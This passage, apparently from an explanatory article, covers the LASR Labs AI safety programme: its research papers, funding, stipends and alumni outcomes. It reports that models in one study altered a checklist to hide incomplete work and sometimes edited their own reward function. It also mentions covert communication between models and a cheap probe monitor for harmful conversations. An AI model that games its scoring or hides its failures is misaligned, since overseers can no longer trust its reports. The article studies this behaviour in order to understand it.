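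The same four participants then asked whether they could build realistic activations from an autoencoder's latents, in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024). They started from real activations in GPT-2 small and moved them step by step towards several kinds of target, 1,000 times for each kind. They recorded the step at which the output changed fastest, then compared the distribution of these steps with the distribution for real targets, on a scale where 0 means identical. Random targets scored 0.45, and targets made from latents that fire about as often as those in a real activation scored 0.28. Also matching the angles between the latents lowered the score to 0.11.

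The team took this as evidence that a real activation is more than a "bag" of unrelated latents. But the best synthetic targets were also closer to the starting points, which made the change come sooner. When the team rescaled the steps to correct for distance, the structured targets scored 0.22 and targets made from randomly chosen latents scored 0.19, so much of the apparent benefit of matching the angles may have come from distance. None of the synthetic activations reproduced the broad flat area around a real one, where small changes have little effect. This is stronger evidence for the team's conclusion, although it comes from one layer of a small model.

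### Learning to cheat within a conversation

The team that worked with Balesni studied reward hacking, in which a model scores highly without achieving the task's purpose. Denison and colleagues had shown earlier in 2024 that training a model on a series of tasks that reward flattery and cheating could lead it to tamper with its own reward. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested whether models would find such strategies without any training. They showed the model its score after each attempt, asked it to reflect on how to do better, and let it try again in the same conversation.

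In the main task, a user asks the model to record whether every item on a checklist is complete. Some items are not, and the model gets a high score only by altering the checklist to hide this. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini never altered the checklist in 10,000 single attempts, but it did in 2% of the runs that allowed reflection. Other models did so in up to 97% of such runs, and more capable models generally found the strategy sooner. No model changed its own reward function through reflection alone.

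The team then trained gpt-4o-mini on successful attempts. In two of the three runs that used attempts made with reflection, the trained model edited its reward function in a few cases. It never did so in the three runs that used single attempts, but this comparison is weak because two of those runs stopped early for lack of successful examples.

The 2% and 97% figures are more persuasive, though the situation was artificial. Honest behaviour always scored badly, so asking the models to improve in effect pressured them to cheat. The o1 models also had only 32 runs each. Even so, the gap between none in 10,000 and 2% is a good reason not to judge a model's safety only by its first answers, especially if it will work in a loop with automatic feedback.

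The fifth paper, *Hidden in Plain Text*, was about the risk of language models communicating secretly with one another and ways to reduce it. According to LASR Labs, NeurIPS 2024 workshops accepted all five papers.

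## 2025 and 2026: paid rounds, money and results

Until 2024 the Labs ran once a year and paid no stipend. LASR Labs started its first paid round in February 2025 and has run two rounds a year since. Participants got £11,000 for thirteen weeks, equivalent to £44,000 a year, plus food, travel and a desk. Those who start in January 2027 will get £15,000, or £60,000 a year. After a first week spent choosing projects, each team now has twelve weeks for research, one more than in 2024.

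In the autumn of 2024, LASR Labs said that its supervisors had come from Apollo Research, Decode Research and leading British universities. By April 2025, it was also naming Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, so both probably supplied supervisors that spring.

| Round | Dates | Weeks | Pay | Teams | Supervisors' employers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
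| 2023 Labs | Summer 2023 | 12 | None | 5 | Probably UK universities |
| 2024 | 1 July – 20 September 2024 | 12 | None (travel and weekday meals only) | Probably 4 | Apollo Research, Decode Research |
| Spring 2025 | 10 February – 9 May 2025 | 13 | £11,000 | Not stated | University of Cambridge; probably Google DeepMind and AISI |
| Summer 2025 | 28 July – 24 October 2025 | 13 | £11,000 | Not stated | Not stated |
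| Winter 2026 | January – April 2026 | 13 | £11,000 | Probably 6 | AISI, University of Cambridge, the non-profit FAR.AI, others |
| Summer 2026 | 20 July – 16 October 2026 | 13 | £11,000 | Probably about 6 | Apollo Research, Google DeepMind, AISI, Arcadia Impact |
| Winter 2027 | 11 January – 9 April 2027 | 13 | £15,000 | Not stated | Not named in the call for applications |

The team numbers for 2026 are estimates from lists of supervisors. In its call for the summer round, LASR Labs named six people who were supervising that winter. In the next call, it listed nine supervisors from the two latest rounds, and six of those names were new. One of the new names was Felix Hofstätter, now at Apollo Research, who took part in the 2023 Labs and was first author of its paper on lying.

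The stated aim has also changed. For both 2025 rounds it was to reduce the risk of "loss of control" to advanced AI, meaning that AI systems act in ways people can no longer stop or correct. In what was apparently the call for winter 2026, LASR Labs wrote instead of existential risk, a wider term that would also cover someone using AI to make a pandemic virus. The change probably made little difference to the research. LASR Labs still had the old wording on its website in February 2026, and none of the topics it listed that year is mainly about misuse. Besides interpretability, they included evaluation awareness (whether a model can tell it is being tested), model organisms (models that researchers train to have a fault, in order to study it) and training dynamics (how a model's behaviour develops as it learns).

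### Arcadia Impact

Arcadia Impact, which runs LASR Labs, also grew out of student groups. Its co-director Joe Hardie started an effective altruism group at the University of Sussex, then worked full-time with others to support similar groups at London universities. In a 2025 blog interview with Gergő Gaspar, Hardie said Arcadia had seven full-time staff. Brandon Riggs and the other co-director, Erin Robertson, worked mostly on LASR Labs. By March 2026 Tamkeen Nawab was recruiting for the programme as well.

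Some of Arcadia's other programmes have a similar format. Arcadia Impact describes its AI Governance Taskforce as a remote, part-time, twelve-week programme in which teams of four experienced professionals write a policy paper. The Taskforce provided project management for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), a review of Google DeepMind's published argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden goals while deceiving the people in charge of it. Arcadia also places engineers on AI safety projects. The first group contributed to Inspect, AISI's published software for testing models.

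LASR Labs is the most selective of these programmes for which Hardie gave figures. About 500 people applied for the summer 2025 round, and Arcadia hired contractors to help read the applications. If that round had six teams, fewer than one applicant in twenty got a place. Past participants include undergraduates, engineers who had spent a decade at Google, and people with doctorates in chemistry or physics who had never worked directly on AI safety. Hardie said most already understood the subject fairly well and wanted to work on it, perhaps because of where Arcadia advertised.

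### Money

Open Philanthropy has paid for most of this. It gave $445,000 to the London Effective Altruism Hub, as Arcadia was then called, for student groups. In November 2023 it gave a further £318,410 for groups at four London universities and a shared office (*Arcadia Impact — University Group Support*). In October 2024 it gave Arcadia £1,256,600, this time naming LASR Labs among the projects.

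LASR Labs' share of that grant is not public. The grant also covered the shared office, effective altruism groups, and Safe AI London, which introduces people in the city to AI safety. The office did not directly benefit the research teams, which work at LISA, a separate organisation. Stipends give a rough lower limit for LASR Labs' share. For six teams of three or four people, they would cost between £198,000 and £264,000 a round, so two rounds of that size would take a third to two-fifths of the grant before any spending on staff, desks or computing.

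The grant was about $1.64 million and Hardie put Arcadia's core budget for the year at about $1.6 million, so Open Philanthropy was probably paying for almost all of Arcadia's core work. Hardie called dependence on one funder the main drawback of the arrangement and said that Arcadia wanted other funders but found them hard to get. Open Philanthropy had sometimes given less than Arcadia asked for, but had never turned down a request outright. In its call for the 2027 round, LASR Labs did not say who would pay for the larger stipends.

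### A cheap detector for high-stakes conversations

The best-documented research from the paid rounds is a method for detecting when a conversation with a language model could lead to serious harm. Having a second model read every conversation is expensive at scale. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) instead trained a probe on activations that the first model already computes when it replies. Four participants in the spring 2025 round did the work, supervised by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov of Cambridge. They preferred probes to sparse autoencoders partly because of faults that Chanin and colleagues had found in the autoencoders during the 2024 round.

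The probe reads layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. Write aᵢ for the model's activation at the i-th token, which is a word or part of a word. The version that the team used most, an attention probe, learns two lists of weights, v and q. The product v·aᵢ measures how high-stakes a token looks, and q·aᵢ decides how much that token counts. In essence, the probe's output is

σ(Σᵢ wᵢ (v·aᵢ)), where wᵢ = exp(q·aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·aⱼ)

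and σ squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1.

In a simplified example, only two words in a prompt matter, "jammer" with a score of 4 and "research" with a score of −2. If they count equally, the average is 1 and the output is 0.73, which suggests high stakes. If "research" gets 90% of the weight, the average falls to −1.4 and the output to 0.20. The team found the same pattern in a real prompt, where the probe reacted to "jammer" but gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as low-stakes.

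GPT-4o wrote the training examples. The first ones were too easy to classify because certain words revealed the answer. The team then had GPT-4o invent situations before writing messages about them in different tones, lengths and languages. The team also discarded examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort too easily. It tested the probes on six existing datasets, which included medical notes and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

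When given a random pair of texts, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, the best probes ranked the high-stakes one higher more than 91% of the time, averaged over the datasets. They did about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters while using roughly a millionth of the computation. The comparison excludes the computation needed to produce the activations, which is reasonable for a company that already runs the model, but an outside monitor would usually have no access to the activations.

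The result looks weaker when false alarms must be rare. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes texts, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. If one conversation in a hundred were high-stakes, the probe would correctly flag 430 out of 100,000 conversations and wrongly flag 990. That is too many mistakes to block users automatically, but it may be acceptable if a flag only leads to a closer look.

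McKenzie and colleagues proposed using the probe as a first filter. When the probe was least certain about a case, they also sent it to a language model and averaged the two scores. Sending 40% of cases to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B worked as well as having that model read everything. They chose the cases closest to the probe's median score, which makes sense here because half of the test examples were high-stakes. In a real service most conversations are presumably harmless, so the median would fall among plainly harmless ones and an operator would need a different cut-off.

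The probe also clearly improved when trained on as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would be used, and with more examples it beat the best prompted language model. The team did not give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples, so those models might have improved as much or more.

Some of its mistakes were rather basic. It classified a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, and changed its answer when the team removed the word "emergency". A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary.

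A larger doubt is that GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, and the team dropped cases that it rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence. The 91% figure therefore applies to cases that were fairly clear by GPT-4o's ratings. People who labelled samples of the data agreed substantially with GPT-4o, sometimes more than with one another. The main idea also has independent support. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, working on jailbreak detection, reached similar conclusions about monitoring that uses little compute at around the same time.

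### Tracing the conference results

In its call for the 2027 round, LASR Labs lists three papers in the main programme of NeurIPS 2025, one of them an oral presentation, and a best paper award at an ICML 2025 workshop. It doesn't name the papers. The oral was *A is for Absorption*, which Chanin and colleagues wrote in the 2024 round. McKenzie and colleagues' spring 2025 paper on probes was also in the main programme. The third NeurIPS paper is harder to identify from what LASR Labs has published.

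The award probably went to the paper on probes too. In July 2025 McKenzie gave the first contributed talk at ICML's Workshop on Actionable Interpretability, which accepted about 80 papers and gave most of them only a poster. But the organisers' list of papers doesn't mark an award, and LASR Labs doesn't say which workshop gave the award.

LASR Labs has credited at least one of these results to the wrong round. Nawab (2026), in *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!*, an email to a mailing list for women in machine learning, credited the spring 2025 cohort with a 50% acceptance rate at NeurIPS and with the oral. The oral came from the year before, which casts some doubt on the 50% as well. If the three NeurIPS papers include *A is for Absorption*, at most two came from the spring cohort, and 50% would be correct if it wrote four. But if the staff counted all three as half of six, the real rate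 was two out of five or six.

Either way, two main conference papers from one round would be better than any earlier round's results. The yearly totals overlap, however, because the paper by Chanin and colleagues counts as a workshop acceptance in 2024 and again towards the 2025 results. LASR Labs has not given an acceptance rate for any round since spring 2025.

Those successes also took longer than thirteen weeks. The spring teams had published only one blog post when Hardie spoke to Gaspar, after applications for the next round had closed. *A is for Absorption* needed further work and reached the main conference more than a year after its round ended. Participants who kept working after they left LASR Labs deserve some of the credit.

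### Team papers or individual mentors

LASR Labs tells applicants that the similar programmes MATS (formerly SERI MATS), PIBBSS, the Pivotal Research Fellowship and ERA are also excellent. It recommends itself to people who want to learn about many kinds of project, write an academic paper, and work in a team whose members keep one another on track. It contrasts this approach with programmes built around individual mentorship or open-ended exploration.

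Teams save supervisors' time and can divide up the work. One participant said in feedback on the 2024 round that dividing the work had made the research go faster. A fixed goal also gives people who have never finished a research project a reason to stop exploring and write something up.

The disadvantage is that each person's ability is harder to judge. The probe paper lists its four LASR participants as equal contributors, which is fair to them, but an employer can learn little from this about who had the ideas or ran the experiments. LASR supervisors can write references, but each divides their attention among three or four people. A mentor who has worked closely with one person for three months can write a much more specific reference.

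A paper deadline may also favour questions that are easy to answer in twelve weeks. LASR Labs warns applicants that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter. But conference reviewers mostly judge whether a paper is sound and new, and have little reason to ask whether it reduces existential risk. The number of acceptances is therefore better evidence of how well the teams carried out their projects than of whether they chose the right ones.

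LASR Labs gives no figures showing that team papers lead to better research or careers than individual mentorship. A simple comparison of results would be hard to interpret anyway, because the programmes choose different applicants. Some busy researchers have returned as supervisors, which is modest evidence in the programme's favour. Stefan Heimersheim supervised in 2024 and 2026, and Krasheninnikov in 2025 and 2026.

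### Ratings and careers

Participants in the 2024 round rated their likelihood of recommending LASR Labs at 9.25 out of 10 on average. Their net promoter score, the percentage who answered 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answered 6 or below, was +75. LASR Labs collected the answers itself and did not say how many people replied. If neither figure is rounded, the number of replies must be a multiple of four, so all of the participants, who probably numbered sixteen, could have replied, or only four or eight of them.

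These are very good scores, especially for a round that paid no stipend. They show that participants who answered were glad they came, but not whether they became better researchers. LASR Labs has not included ratings in its calls for later rounds.

LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. It names employers such as AISI, Apollo Research, OpenAI and the EU's AI Act office, but not the number of alumni it counted, how it reached them, or how long they stayed in the field. The 2023 and 2024 rounds had about 38 participants between them, and the two rounds of 2025 probably brought the total to between 60 and 85 by early 2026. LASR Labs gave the same 90% figure in its calls for summer 2026 and winter 2027, although another cohort had finished in between.

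What counts as work in AI safety also matters. A permanent job at AISI clearly does, but a PhD, a short fellowship or a few months of unpaid work with a former supervisor might count too. The only published numbers for particular employers are much smaller. In the call for the 2024 round, Robertson reported that three of the 22 participants in the 2023 Labs were at AISI and one was at OpenAI. Several more were working with their supervisors or doing relevant PhDs. That was less than a year after the programme, so others may have found jobs later.

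Even if the 90% is accurate, many of these people might have entered the field without LASR Labs. They had passed a coding test and an interview, and most were already interested in AI safety. Hofstätter, for example, gained a paper and a supervisor through the 2023 Labs and later joined Apollo Research, but the Long-Term Future Fund was already willing to support him while he took part.

ARENA, a machine learning bootcamp at LISA, publishes more about itself. James Fox has posted impact reports that assess it against criteria set in advance, such as whether participants gained skills and found a place in the field. LASR Labs could go further with little extra work, because it already has the test and interview results of people it turned down. It could ask those who narrowly missed a place what they were doing a year later, and compare them with those who narrowly got one. The groups would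 be small, but the 90% would look much less impressive if 80% of the near misses were also working in AI safety than if only 30% were.
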